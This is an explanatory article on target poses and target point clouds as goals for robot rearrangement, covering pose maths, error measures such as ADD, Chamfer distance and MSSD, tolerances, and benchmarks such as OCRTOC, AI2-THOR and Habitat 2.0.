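# Target poses and target point clouds as goals for robots that rearrange objects

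## What does it mean to give a robot a target pose or a target point cloud?

In robotics, a geometric goal specifies where objects should be when a task ends, but not how the robot should get them there. Such goals suit rearrangement, the task of bringing a physical scene into a specified state, as in setting a table or stocking a shelf. The goal can be a target pose, which is the position and orientation an object should end in, or a target point cloud, which is the set of 3D points the object's surface should occupy.

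Researchers often test these ideas by having a robot arm hang a mug on a rack by its handle. *RiEMann* (2024), which describes a way to learn such tasks from demonstrations, used a mug measuring about 10 cm and a rack 35 cm high. Suppose one peg of such a rack sticks out horizontally, 30 cm above the table. The target pose might then place the centre of the mug's base 24 cm above the table and 15 cm in from its edge, with the handle pointing straight up and the rim facing sideways. The target point cloud would be a list of perhaps a thousand coordinate triples that trace the surface of a mug already hanging there. Neither goal includes the peg, the robot's fingers or the path from table to rack.

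### Frames, poses and clouds

A position has meaning only relative to something else, so *Robotic Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2020), a set of MIT course notes, starts with frames. A frame is an origin with three perpendicular axes. The world frame is fixed to the room or the table. Each object also has its own frame, which moves with it, and the object's pose is the position and orientation of that frame relative to the world frame.

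A translation shifts an object without turning it. A rotation turns it about a fixed point. Any motion of a rigid object combines the two, and SE(3), the special Euclidean group, is the set of all such motions in three dimensions. The rule for a single point of the object is

x' = Rx + t

where x holds the point's coordinates in the object's own frame, R is a 3×3 rotation matrix, t is the translation, and x' holds the point's coordinates in the world.

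The mug's frame has its origin at the centre of the base, with the x-axis towards the handle and the z-axis up through the rim. The middle of the handle is then at x = (6, 0, 5), in centimetres. The peg runs parallel to the world's x-axis, at y = 20 and z = 30. The rotation that turns the handle upwards and lines up its opening with the peg sends any point (a, b, c) to (b, c, a), so Rx = (0, 5, 6). Adding t = (50, 15, 24) gives x' = (50, 20, 30), a point on the peg. Applying the target pose in the same way to every point of a surface model of the mug gives a target point cloud.

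A rigid pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, but software usually stores it as more than six numbers. Tedrake explains that describing orientation with three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) fails when the pitch reaches a right angle, because roll and yaw then become indistinguishable, and that a proper representation of rotations needs at least four numbers. The hanging mug has this pitch because its x-axis points at the ceiling.

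If the robot knows the mug's current and target poses, it can compute the required motion by undoing the current pose and then applying the target pose. *RiEMann* writes this as the target transform times the inverse of the object's current transform. On the real robot, where the point clouds are noisy and partly hidden, it skips this step and uses the predicted target pose directly. Tedrake describes pick and place as making the object's pose equal the desired one. The mug moves with the gripper only while the gripper is closed, so a target pose for the mug can be converted into one for the gripper.

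The robot still needs a way to move its arm to reach the goal. A motion planner is a program that searches for a collision-free path for the arm between two configurations. *TAX-Pose* (Pan, Okorn and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to predict where the mug should go and a motion planner to find a path that takes it there. A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that turns what the robot senses and its goal into actions, moment by moment. *Dex4D* (Kuang, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains such a policy for a robot hand, with target points as the goal.

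Point clouds usually come from depth cameras. Each pixel of a depth image holds the distance to the nearest surface in that direction, and a program can convert those distances into points using the camera's lens parameters. As Tedrake points out, the camera captures only what is in its line of sight. The back of the mug is missing, and so is the underside while the mug stands on the table. A target cloud recorded by photographing a correctly hung mug therefore describes only part of the mug, and which part depends on the camera's position.

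### Rearrangement as a formal problem

Showing a robot a finished arrangement and having it build the same thing is an old idea. *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* (Winston, 1971) described an early system that viewed a structure of blocks through a camera, worked out the position and size of each block, and built a copy from spare parts.

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, call this "copy demo" seminal and set out a formal definition of the whole class of tasks. The state of the world is a list of poses, one for each of n rigid parts:

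S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, with every Sᵢ = SE(3)

The mug and the rack are two parts, so together they have twelve degrees of freedom. A cabinet with a door also counts as two parts, although the hinge rules out most combinations of their poses. The task starts in a state s₀ and should end in a state s∗ in the goal set S∗, which contains every final state that would count as success. One convenient way to define S∗ is with a finite list of yes-or-no tests, all of which the final state must pass.

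The robot normally has access to neither the starting state s₀ nor the set of goal states S∗. It receives a goal specification g = φ(s₀, S∗), where the function φ produces something the robot can use, such as coordinates, a picture or a sentence. Rearrangement means using g and the robot's own sensor readings to bring the environment from s₀ to any state in S∗. The designer of the experiment usually knows S∗ and uses it for scoring.

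The distinction between g and S∗ matters even for one mug, because a single target pose is often only one member of S∗. The mug could hang a centimetre further along the peg, at a different angle around it, or on another peg. *Deep SE(3)-Equivariant Geometric Reasoning for Precise Placement Tasks* (2024) reports large rotation errors for predictions that would have hung the mug successfully, because the mug turns freely about the peg and the demonstration showed only one of many possible angles. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each pose of the rack allows only one correct pose of the mug. *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* (2023) instead predicts a set of SE(3) transforms, from which the robot can look for one it can carry out.

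Batra and colleagues name five kinds of goal specification:

- A GeometricGoal describes the transformation that an object should undergo between the start and the goal state.
- An ImageGoal is a picture of the scene in the goal state, which leaves open the place of anything out of view.
- A LanguageGoal is a description in words, such as an instruction to move a chair to the right of the sofa, and several final states may fit it.
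- An ExperienceGoal lets the robot explore the environment in its goal state first, so that the later task is to make it the way it was before.
- A PredicateGoal is a set of logical conditions, for example that a certain plate is on a certain table.

Geometric goals vary in detail. At the coarsest level, g gives only the target position of the object's centre of mass relative to its start. This leaves orientation unspecified, so a mug at the right spot with its handle pointing at the floor would also meet the goal. A bounding box, the smallest box that encloses the object, adds the object's extent and, if the box can tilt, some of its orientation. But the box looks the same upside down unless someone labels its corners. A full pose removes this ambiguity. With several objects, g becomes a list with one entry for each object to be moved. It is usually much smaller than the state because it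 omits most of the things in a room.

A target point cloud, though not on this list, works like a GeometricGoal that specifies points instead of coordinates for a frame. A goal can also be a test applied to a point cloud. In *Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement* (2025), an action is an SE(3) motion applied to one object's points, and a function takes the resulting cloud and returns 0 or 1 to indicate whether the task is complete.

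The state space of Batra and colleagues leaves out velocities, masses, friction coefficients and time. They explain that it serves only to specify the problem, meaning the start, the acceptable ends and the goal specification, and they take no position on the states that a solution passes through. A mug at rest on its peg and a mug swinging through the same pose therefore count as the same state. They still recommend that robots work in the physical world or in a simulator with real dynamics, where forces move the objects, so friction affects how a robot can solve the task even though the goal cannot specify it. The definition also covers only rigid objects and objects with rigid, jointed parts, which excludes pouring coffee, chopping onions and folding towels.

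### What each format needs

Both formats need a shared world frame for their coordinates to have meaning. Programs that exchange a pose must also agree on where the object's own frame sits. Suppose one program puts the mug's origin at the centre of the base, as above, and another puts it 5 cm higher, in the middle of the mug. The second program can reach the same R and t exactly and still hold the handle 5 cm to the side of the peg.

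For a known product with a computer model, the model file defines the frame. For an unfamiliar object, somebody has to choose one. *Pose Anything Anywhere* (2026) uses no model and defines the object's standard pose with one reference image, the anchor view. *Prior-free relative 6D pose estimation of multiple object instances* (2026) uses no reference images either. It takes a single depth image showing several copies of an unknown object, and can estimate only the pose of one copy relative to another.

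A target point cloud shows the object's surface where it should be, so it doesn't require choosing an object frame. Its weakness is that its points have no identities, so nothing in the data marks which point is the tip of a mug's handle. *PointNet* (2016), which introduced a neural network for point clouds, treats a cloud as an unordered set, so the network has to give the same answer for all N! orderings of N points. Two clouds of the same mug also don't contain the same physical points, because each observation samples the surface anew.

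A program can recover a pose from two point clouds if it knows which points match, which is called correspondence. It does this by registration, which finds the R and t that minimise the sum of ‖Rmᵢ + t − sᵢ‖², where mᵢ and sᵢ are matched points in the two clouds. Tedrake shows that this problem has an efficient exact solution when the matches are known. When they are not, the usual algorithm, iterative closest point, pairs each point with its nearest neighbour, solves for R and t, and repeats. It can settle on a wrong alignment if the first guess is poor. Kuang and colleagues keep the matches from the outset by tracking points on the object, and they give their policy each point's current and target positions as six numbers. They argue that encoding the two clouds separately discards information that is critical for telling poses apart.

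Rotating a plain cup without a handle a quarter turn about its axis changes its pose, but its surface still occupies the same space. Both orientations therefore match the same target cloud, without any special rule for symmetry. If the cup is printed on one side, however, a target cloud can't specify that this side should face the front unless its points include colour.

Dighe and Dantu (2026), in *Rotation-Aware Point-Cloud Embeddings for Vision-Based In-Hand Reorientation*, compared the formats in simulation, with a robot hand turning four household objects to target orientations in 100 trials each. A policy that received exact poses from the simulator succeeded every time. When a pose estimator supplied the object's pose from camera images instead, successes fell to between 33 and 58 in 100. Their own policy compared the current cloud with the target cloud, using a network trained to reflect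 the angle between two orientations. It also succeeded every time, though more slowly than the policy with exact poses. A standard point-cloud network in the same role learned nothing useful. I think the pose estimator's results mainly show how hard it is to estimate a pose when fingers partly hide the object, rather than a weakness of poses as goals. The objects were also easy to turn, and Dighe and Dantu made each target cloud by rotating a known model to a chosen orientation, so they still needed a target pose to make the cloud.

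A target pose or point cloud made for one mug does not automatically work for another. *kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019) shows a scaled-down mug in exactly the target pose of the original, with its handle missing the rack completely. In the example above, a mug two-thirds the size has the middle of its handle at (4, 0, 3.3), and the target pose moves that point to (50, 18.3, 28), about 2.6 cm from the peg. A point cloud recorded from the large mug also fails as a target, because the small mug cannot match all those points in any pose. *kPAM* instead sets targets for a few labelled points, such as the centre of the handle, and the rest of the pose follows from them. Its robot hung every regular-sized test mug in every trial, and succeeded in half of the trials with mugs whose handles measured less than 2 cm in height or width.

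## How is it decided that an object has reached its target?

No robot puts a mug exactly at its target pose, so evaluators have to choose a measure of how far the result is from the target and a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as success. The choice of measure matters because two common measures differ by a factor of about eighty for a mug whose handle points the wrong way.

In a simulator, the scoring program can read the mug's final pose directly, but on a real table a camera system has to estimate it. Many of the measures below come from research on pose estimation, where they compare an estimated pose with the true one. They work equally well for comparing a final pose with a target.

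### Position, orientation and overlap

Let R and t be the rotation and translation of the object's final pose, and R∗ and t∗ those of its target pose. The translation error is

e = ‖t − t∗‖

This is the straight-line distance between the two positions of the object's origin, usually in millimetres or centimetres. The rotation error is an angle. Any two orientations differ by a single turn about some axis, and the size of that turn is

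θ = arccos((trace(RᵀR∗) − 1) / 2)

where the trace is the sum of the three numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The angle runs from 0° to 180°. Dighe and Dantu compute it from quaternions, which store an orientation as four numbers, using the formula 2 arccos|⟨q, q∗⟩|. The absolute value is there because q and −q describe the same orientation. Their robot hand succeeds when the angle drops below a threshold.

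The survey *Deep Learning-Based Object Pose Estimation* (2024) describes a common rule in which a pose has to meet both an angle limit and a distance limit. For instance, *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025) reports results at 5° and 2 cm, 5° and 5 cm, and 10° and 5 cm.

The same rotation error can be harmless for one object and serious for another. An error of 5° moves a point 10 cm from the origin by about 0.9 cm, but a point one metre away, such as the far end of a broom, by almost 9 cm. The translation error also depends on where the origin is. If a mug tilts about the centre of its base, an origin there doesn't move, but an origin at the rim does.

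Batra and colleagues suggest that designers could ignore rotation and measure only the distance between centres of mass, or combine that distance with the rotation angle. They also suggest 3D intersection over union (IoU), which covers position and orientation in one number:

IoU = volume(A ∩ A∗) / volume(A ∪ A∗)

Here A is the region that the object occupies and A∗ is the region it should occupy. IoU has no unit and ranges from 0, when the regions don't overlap, to 1, when they match perfectly. A 10 cm cube that is 1 cm off along one of its edges scores 0.82, and one that is 1 cm off along all three scores 0.57. A book 2 cm thick that lies 1 cm too high scores only 0.33, so the same IoU threshold is much stricter for thin objects. IoU also can't distinguish a near miss from a distant one if neither overlaps the target, because both score 0.

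### Distances between points

The average distance between corresponding points, ADD, uses N points x from a model of the object's surface. It compares where each point ended up with where that same point should be:

ADD = (1/N) Σₓ ‖(Rx + t) − (R∗x + t∗)‖

The result is a length that combines translation and rotation and doesn't depend on the choice of origin. A common pass mark is 10% of the object's diameter, here the largest distance between any two of its points.

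ADD is too strict for a plain can, because a turn about the can's axis moves every point on the wall without changing anything that matters. The closest-point version, ADD-S (some authors write ADI), compares each point with whichever point of the target is nearest:

ADD-S = (1/N) Σₓ minᵧ ‖(Rx + t) − (R∗y + t∗)‖

where y also ranges over the points of the model.

Both formulas need a model of the object. Chamfer distance needs only two point clouds, P for the final state and Q for the target. It takes the mean distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud, in both directions, and averages the two means:

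CD = ½ [meanₚ min_q ‖p − q‖ + mean_q minₚ ‖p − q‖]

The distances need to be measured in both directions. If the handle had broken off the mug, every remaining point would still lie on the target surface, and only the distances from the target back to the mug would reveal the missing part. Some papers add the two means or square the distances, so Chamfer figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

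Earth mover's distance pairs each point of one cloud with exactly one point of the other, and chooses the pairing π with the smallest average distance:

EMD = min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − q_π(i)‖

This form assumes that both clouds have N points. Each target point can be matched only once, so EMD also depends on how much material is in each place. If two heaps of sand should be equally large but one ends up with three quarters of the sand, most points will still have a near neighbour in the target cloud, and the Chamfer distance stays small. EMD is larger because the surplus points in one heap must be matched to target points in the other.

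Cloud measures are especially useful for materials that have no single pose. In *DefFlow*, Singh, Orozco and colleagues (2026) trained policies to bring sand, rope and cloth into target shapes. For sand, their best policy reached a Chamfer distance of 0.82 cm, an EMD of 1.76 cm and an IoU of 0.64. The measures sometimes ranked policies differently. A policy that predicted only the motion of the robot's gripper scored better than another on Chamfer distance (0.95 against 0.99 cm) and EMD (2.02 against 2.27 cm), but slightly worse on IoU (0.578 against 0.584). These differences are small compared with the variation between trials, so they are weak evidence for either policy.

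### A mug with its handle on the wrong side

In this hypothetical example, a mug's wall has a radius of 4 cm. Of the points on the mug's surface, 95% are on the wall and 5% on the handle, which are on average 2 cm beyond the wall. The robot puts the mug in the right place but turns it 180° about its axis, so the handle points the wrong way.

Every point moves to the opposite side of the axis. A wall point travels 8 cm and a handle point travels 12 cm on average, so

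ADD = 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 12 = 8.2 cm

For ADD-S, each wall point has a target point right next to it, because the turned wall occupies the same space as before. Only the handle points have any distance to cover, about 2 cm to the nearest part of the wall:

ADD-S = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 cm

Chamfer distance gives the same answer because the calculation is identical in both directions. For EMD, the best pairing leaves the wall points where they are and matches the handle points across a 12 cm gap, giving 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 cm. The remaining values assume that the handle also makes up 5% of the mug's material.

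| Measure | Value for the turned mug |
|---|---|
| Translation error, with the origin on the axis | 0 |
| Distance between centres of mass | 6 mm |
| Rotation angle | 180° |
| IoU | 0.90 |
| ADD | 8.2 cm |
| ADD-S | 1 mm |
| Chamfer distance | 1 mm |
| Earth mover's distance | 6 mm |

If the mug is 10 cm tall, its diameter is about 13 cm and the usual pass mark is 1.3 cm. The turned mug fails clearly under ADD and passes easily under ADD-S. Researchers conventionally use ADD-S only for objects that look the same from different sides, which should exclude a mug. But Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, warn that ADD-S can give misleadingly low errors for poses an observer could tell apart.

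Real point clouds make the problem worse. The calculation above assumes that the gaps between points are too small to matter. With two separate random samples of about 1,000 points each, a point on this mug's wall is typically 2.5 mm from its nearest neighbour in the other sample. A perfectly placed mug would therefore have a Chamfer distance of about 2.5 mm, and the turned mug about 3.5 mm, so a threshold of 5 mm would accept both. Nearest-neighbour distances are also awkward for steering a robot because, as Dighe and Dantu point out, the nearest neighbours can switch abruptly as the object turns.

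### Equivalent poses

A plain can has an equivalent pose for every angle about its axis, and twice as many if its top and bottom look alike. A target pose specifies only one of them. To account for this, evaluations usually list the object's symmetries, the motions that leave it looking the same, and take the smallest error over the list. *SE(3)-PoseFlow* does this with the rotation angle as the error.

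BOP, a series of public competitions in pose estimation that began in 2017, builds the same idea into a measure called maximum symmetry-aware surface distance, or MSSD. With S as a symmetry from the object's list, and x as a point of its model, the formula is

MSSD = min over S of max over x of ‖(Rx + t) − (R∗Sx + t∗)‖

For each symmetry, the formula takes the distance between the furthest point and its place, and the result is the smallest of these distances. A plain can turned about its axis has an MSSD of almost zero. No symmetry of the mug matches its turn, so its MSSD is at least 12 cm, the distance the handle moved. Hodaň and colleagues prefer the maximum to an average because an average depends on how densely the model's points cover each part. In a model of a fuse, for example, the many points on the screw thread dominate the average. In the mug example, halving the number of handle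 points would halve ADD-S but leave MSSD unchanged.

The result depends on the list of symmetries. BOP's organisers first look for motions that leave the shape nearly unchanged. They compare the model before and after the motion, find the point on either copy that is furthest from the other, and accept the motion if that distance is below 15 mm or 10% of the diameter, whichever is larger. A handle that sticks out 2 cm rules out the mug's rotations. On a jug with a diameter of 40 cm, the limit is 4 cm, so a lip that sticks out 3 cm would not break the symmetry of its shape. The organisers then remove any motion that they judge by eye would be revealed by the object's printing or colouring. A computer can't check infinitely many angles, so they replace a continuous symmetry with small steps that move no point by more than 1% of the diameter. A can 7 cm wide and 11 cm tall needs about 170 steps.

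Printing strongly affects whether groceries count as symmetric. *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation* (2026) compares BOP's lists with its own count of symmetric shapes. All 28 toy groceries in the HOPE set have symmetric shapes, but none is symmetric once the printing counts. The designer has to decide whether the printing counts, because a package with its label facing the back of the shelf is in the right pose for some tasks but not for others.

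A pose can also be ambiguous from one viewpoint but not from others. When a cup's handle is hidden behind its body, for example, several poses produce the same image (*Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects*, 2021). *DiffusionNOCS* (2024) ran its pose estimator 20 times on each of several objects, starting from different random noise. The estimates for a mug clustered around definite orientations when the handle was visible, but spread over the directions in which it could be pointing when it was hidden.

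BOP uses a separate measure for this case, called visible surface discrepancy (VSD). It compares the two poses pixel by pixel from the camera's viewpoint and calculates the share of pixels where the visible surfaces differ by more than a set distance. Poses that look the same from the camera therefore count as equal. This is a fair way to score a pose estimator, which has no information about what the camera doesn't show, but a riskier way to test whether a robot has finished, because the hidden handle may still point the wrong way. Hodaň and colleagues note that visible surfaces can be enough for a gripper with suction cups.

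BOP also uses MSPD, a version of MSSD that measures the error in image pixels and suits augmented reality. BOP's *Tasks* page still lists all three measures for finding objects whose identities the method is given in advance, but only MSSD and MSPD when it must also detect them. In BOP's 2026 challenge, which R6D (2026) describes, methods instead predict boxes around objects mentioned in a text query, so the 2025 edition remains the latest for six-dimensional poses.

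### How close is close enough?

The right tolerance depends on what the object is for. Batra and colleagues contrast a book, which may be fine anywhere on a table, with a flower that has to go into a narrow vase. *Object Pose Estimation in Robotics Revisited* (2019) measured such differences by having a robot arm attempt four tasks many times with slightly wrong poses. It detected success from the final pose of the parts and from torque readings. Three tasks involved fitting motor parts together, and the fourth, dropping a part into a container, tolerated pose errors about ten times as large.

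Pose-estimation benchmarks usually scale the tolerance to the object's size. For MSSD, BOP uses ten thresholds from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter, calculates the share of correct poses at each, and averages the shares. For a mug 13 cm in diameter, the thresholds run from 6.5 mm to 6.5 cm. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall score of 82.1 out of 100 for the best method on objects it had not trained on, and 85.6 for the best method on familiar objects. These are strong results, but most of the thresholds are generous, so the scores don't show that a robot could fit a peg into a tight hole.

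An industrial competition in 2025 used fixed thresholds, from 2 to 20 mm, instead of thresholds scaled to object size. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) entered two methods and compared them on public data in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*. The method that combined several camera views scored slightly higher than the other with thresholds scaled to object size (0.848 against 0.825), but lower with thresholds in millimetres (0.632 against 0.669).

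The ranking changed again when a real robot had to pick parts out of a bin and place them. The method that scored 0.54 for accuracy in the previous round came third, and the one that scored 0.31 came first. Huang and colleagues explain that the grasping test needed less precision than the millimetre scores, and that the winning method missed fewer parts. The organisers published only the rankings for the final round, so the size of the difference is unknown.

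A tolerance can also be too loose for the robot's next step. *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026) simulated a robot that plans a grasp from an estimated pose. With the correct pose, the robot chose a successful grasp in 85.6% of scenes. Random rotation errors with a standard deviation of 5° left every pose within the usual 10% pass mark but lowered grasp success to 80.9%. Translation errors of 5 mm along each axis left 95.1% of poses within the mark and lowered success to 75.9%. These errors concern an object's starting pose, but the same pass mark applied to a target pose could also accept errors that make the next grasp less reliable.

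Some error measures predict grasp failure better than others. *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026) compared six measures with estimated grasp success. Success fell clearly as translation error, ADD, ADD-S or MSSD rose, but had little relation to rotation error alone or to MSPD. The weak relation to rotation error may be partly because the same angle moves the surface of a large object further than that of a small one.

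When a task involves several objects, their errors have to be combined into one score. Batra and colleagues give each object its own tolerance and report the share of objects that fall within it, and they advise against averaging the distances. Suppose one robot places nine objects perfectly and leaves the tenth 3 m away, while another places all ten objects 10 cm from their targets. The average error is 30 cm for the first robot and 10 cm for the second. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the first scores 90% and the second 0%, which reflects much better how much of the arrangement each robot completed.

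The cloth experiments of Singh and colleagues show a similar effect across trials. Two policies had average errors of 4.77 cm and 6.06 cm, but came within 3 cm of the target almost equally often, in 33.3% and 32.3% of trials respectively. The second policy's errors varied much more, so a minority of very bad trials probably raised its average.

Measuring the share of objects within tolerance has its own drawback. With a tolerance of 5 cm, an error of 4.9 cm counts as a success and one of 5.1 cm as a complete failure, and reducing an error doesn't change the score unless it crosses the threshold. Averaging over several thresholds, as BOP does, reduces this problem. Tolerances can also be hidden from the robot. Batra and colleagues suggest that working out a sensible tolerance for each kind of object could be part of the task, which would require the robot to know things about the objects,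 such as that vases are narrow.

### The key in the lock

Batra and colleagues argue that a simple target is often enough, because most of the states it leaves open are physically impossible. In their example, a key has to go into a lock, and the target gives only the position of the key's centre of mass. The lock is solid apart from the keyhole, so the centre can reach that position only if the blade is inside, and the blade fits only at the right orientation. The designer therefore doesn't need to specify the orientation.

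This depends on where the key's centre of mass is. If a key has a 3 cm blade and a heavy head that puts its centre of mass 3.5 cm from the tip, the centre is still 5 mm in front of the lock when the key is fully inserted. A robot could pass the test without inserting the key, by holding it flat in front of the keyhole with its centre at that point. If the test waits until the robot has let go and everything has come to rest, the key falls and the robot fails. So unless the centre of mass ends up inside the lock, the argument holds only if there is gravity and the gripper has released the key, as well as a solid lock.

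Checking whether a key is in its keyhole also requires a tight tolerance. If the tolerance is 3 cm, the key can count as inserted when its tip is just touching the keyhole. With a tolerance of 2 mm, a correctly aligned key has to be at least 2.8 cm in.

A test that checks only the position of a key's centre of mass can't show whether the door is unlocked. The key turns about an axis along its blade, and its centre of mass lies on or close to that axis, so the centre hardly moves. If the purpose is to unlock the door, the target has to include the key's angle.

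The exact condition is that every state that passes the test and in which the objects can come to rest belongs to the goal set S∗. A tower of blocks, another of Batra and colleagues' examples, meets this condition well. A block can't stay at the height of the fifth layer unless something holds it up, so testing each block's height also checks much of the tower below it. Books on a shelf also meet the condition if their order doesn't matter. One region the size of the shelf can be the target for all of them, and the task gets harder as the shelf fills.

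A mug on an open table does not meet the condition if the handle's direction matters, because the mug can rest at any angle about its axis. It can also rest upside down. If the centre of mass of a 10 cm mug is 4.5 cm above its base, turning the mug over raises the centre by only 1 cm, so the upside-down mug is still within a tolerance of 2 cm.

Batra and colleagues say that a cup with a target height a few millimetres above the table might have to stand on its saucer, but only if few other objects are around. A coaster of the same thickness would put the cup at the same height. Errors that are each within tolerance can also add up. With a tolerance of 2 cm, a cup 2 cm too far left and a saucer 2 cm too far right both pass, although the cup is 4 cm off-centre on the saucer and may be standing on the rim. For such cases, Batra and colleagues allow a test of the cup's pose relative to the saucer,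 with its own tolerance.

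## What do rearrangement benchmarks ask for, and how well do systems do?

A rearrangement benchmark is a fixed set of scenes, goals and scoring rules that lets researchers compare robots, nearly always in simulation. The goal given to the robot often takes a different form from the test used to score it. In one widely used benchmark, the robot receives no coordinates. It explores a tidy room, the simulator moves a few objects, and the robot has to put them back. The scoring program then compares each object's position with where it belongs. A robot can fail because it didn't detect that a cup had moved, a mistake that a list of target poses would have prevented.

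### How much of the handling does the simulator do?

Scores also depend on how much of the physical work the simulator takes over. Batra and colleagues describe three levels.

The most abstract form of manipulation is the "magic pointer", an idea borrowed from video games. The robot has no physical arm. Instead, it chooses a point in its camera image, and the simulator traces a straight line from the camera through that point. If the first object on the line is within range, the robot picks it up and can carry it elsewhere and release it. In some versions, the robot carries the object in an invisible backpack.

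At the middle level, the robot has a simulated arm that must reach around obstacles, but grasping is automatic. The simulator attaches an object to the hand when the hand is close enough and the robot issues a pick command.

At the most realistic level, the simulator computes the contact forces between the robot's fingers and the object. The fingers have to close on surfaces they can hold, and the object can slip or tip over.

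The level determines which mistakes can lower the score. With a magic pointer, a robot that would have crushed a paper cup scores the same as one that would have held it gently, because the simulator never computes a grip. With automatic grasping, the arm's movements matter and a benchmark can penalise hard collisions, but a greasy plate is still as easy to hold as a sponge. A bad grasp can cause a failure only if the simulator models contact physics. Even then, a clumsy grasp doesn't lower the score if the object still ends up in the right place. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against directly comparing results from different levels.

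### The five testbeds of 2020

Batra and colleagues released five sets of tasks with their proposal, in four existing simulators.

| Task | Goal given to the robot | Test of the final state | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping: two arms with spades move ten boxes into a bin | A condition to satisfy | Share of boxes in the bin | Contact physics |
| Table organisation (OCRTOC): one arm arranges objects on a table | Target poses | Pose error within each object's threshold | Contact physics, then a real robot |
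| Storing groceries: one arm moves seven products to a shelf | One target volume for all products | Position inside the volume | Contact physics |
| Room rearrangement (AI2-THOR): up to five changed objects | A visit to the room in its goal state | Overlap of bounding boxes, openness of doors | Magic pointer |
| House clean-up (Habitat): two to five objects in an unfurnished house | Target positions of centres of mass | Distance below 1 m | Magic pointer |

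In the grocery task, all seven products have the same target, the space above the shelf. A robot that spreads the first few products across the middle may leave no room for the rest, so the best solutions require planning the order of the products and where each one goes, although the goal specifies neither. The test checks only position, so a box of crackers passes even if it is on its side or upside down.

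In the house clean-up, an object can pass anywhere within a metre of its target, even on the wrong side of a wall. This generous tolerance suits a task that mainly tests whether a robot can find things and carry them to the right part of a house.

OCRTOC, the Open Cloud Robot Table Organization Challenge, is the only one of the five benchmarks that specifies a full target pose for each object. The organisers ran it alongside a robotics conference in 2020. Teams practised on 1,100 pairs of start and target scenes, and the organisers scored their programs on 300 new pairs. In a second stage, the programs controlled a real arm with a two-finger gripper and two depth cameras.

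The tasks had five levels of difficulty. At the first level, the robot arranged five simple objects, such as boxes and cans, side by side. From the third level on, the targets included stacked boxes or a cup on a saucer. The fifth level added ten objects that were not part of the target arrangement and did not count towards the score. Teams usually received an exact 3D model of each object. For some of the hardest tasks, they received only a model of a similar object from the same category, so a target pose could not depend on the object's exact shape.

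OCRTOC's main score was the number of objects within their thresholds. The organisers also measured the average error in centimetres and the time taken. Batra and colleagues describe the contest's rules but not its results.

### Restoring a room from memory

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) introduces 6,000 tasks set in 120 household rooms in the AI2-THOR simulator. The robot first has up to 250 actions to explore the room in its goal state. The simulator then removes the robot, changes one to five objects, and puts the robot back. Most changes move a small object, such as a cup, but some open or close a large one, such as a fridge. In an easier, one-phase variant, the robot sees the goal room and the changed room from the same viewpoint at every step, so it doesn't have to remember the goal state.

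A moved object counts as restored if its 3D bounding box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box at the target. A box 10 cm on each side can be up to 3.3 cm off along one edge and still pass. Weihs and colleagues point out that an object can also pass with a completely wrong orientation. A door or drawer must be within 0.2 of its target openness, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Broken objects always fail.

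The strictest measure, success, is the share of tasks in which every object matches its goal at the end. A second measure, "fixed strict", is the share of misplaced objects that the robot restores, but it is zero if the robot displaces any other object.

*Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest results for the two-phase task. It uses the 2023 edition because systems could exploit a fault in how the 2022 edition handled opening and closing objects. Two systems from 2022, TIDEE and MaSS, succeeded in 1.0% and 2.1% of the test tasks, and a 2024 system called CAVR succeeded in 8.9%. The new system succeeded in 18.5%, with a fixed strict score of 40.6%. This is rapid progress, but more than four in five rooms still ended with at least one object wrong.

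Their system turns its memory of the room into a geometric goal. During the first visit, it stores point clouds and the viewpoints it recorded them from. When it returns, it compares the old and new clouds from matching viewpoints and keeps the points that have appeared or disappeared. It groups these points into objects and uses a network to match each newly appeared shape to a missing one.

The system then tries an action, such as picking up the object or opening it, and counts the points that still differ. If the number hasn't fallen by more than 50, it tries another action. Repeated attempts account for most of the improvement. Success was 11.3% with a single attempt per object and 17.1% with repeated attempts in random order, although the average number of attempts rose from 1.33 to 2.16. A wrong attempt matters little with a magic pointer, but on a real robot it could damage something.

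The most common remaining cause of failure was that the robot had not detected a change. Success fell to 11.3% on a harder set of tasks that Liu and colleagues built, with several rooms, furniture to push and new objects to remove.

The newest score on the one-phase variant is low, even though this variant should be easier. *EnvDreamer* (2026), which describes a way to generate simulated homes for training, reports a score of 8.1 for a policy trained first on those homes and 3.2 for one trained only on the benchmark. These policies used only colour images, whereas Liu and colleagues' system also measured depth, so we can't tell from these scores which form of the goal is harder.

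### Coordinates in a furnished apartment

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced three longer tasks for a wheeled robot with one arm. In TidyHouse, the robot moves five objects to other pieces of furniture. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts one in. In SetTable, it takes a bowl from a closed drawer and a piece of fruit from a closed fridge, and puts the fruit in the bowl on a table.

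These descriptions are only for human readers. For each object, the robot receives the current and target positions of the centre of mass. The episode succeeds if every object ends within 15 cm of its target, in any orientation. It fails if the robot's accumulated contact force exceeds a limit.

A tolerance of 15 cm is too loose to check whether the fruit is in the bowl. Suppose the bowl is 16 cm wide and in the right place, and the apple is 7.5 cm wide. If the apple is on the table, touching the outside of the bowl, its centre is about 12 cm from the bowl's axis. It would pass even if the target were a few centimetres higher than the apple's centre.

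Picking is much easier because the hand automatically grasps any object within 15 cm and the object never slips. Szot and colleagues trained one policy without cameras, giving it only the object's coordinates and its own joint positions. In unseen apartment layouts, it still picked up the right object in 78% of trials by moving slowly and feeling its way past other objects. However, it exceeded the force limit twice as often as policies with cameras.

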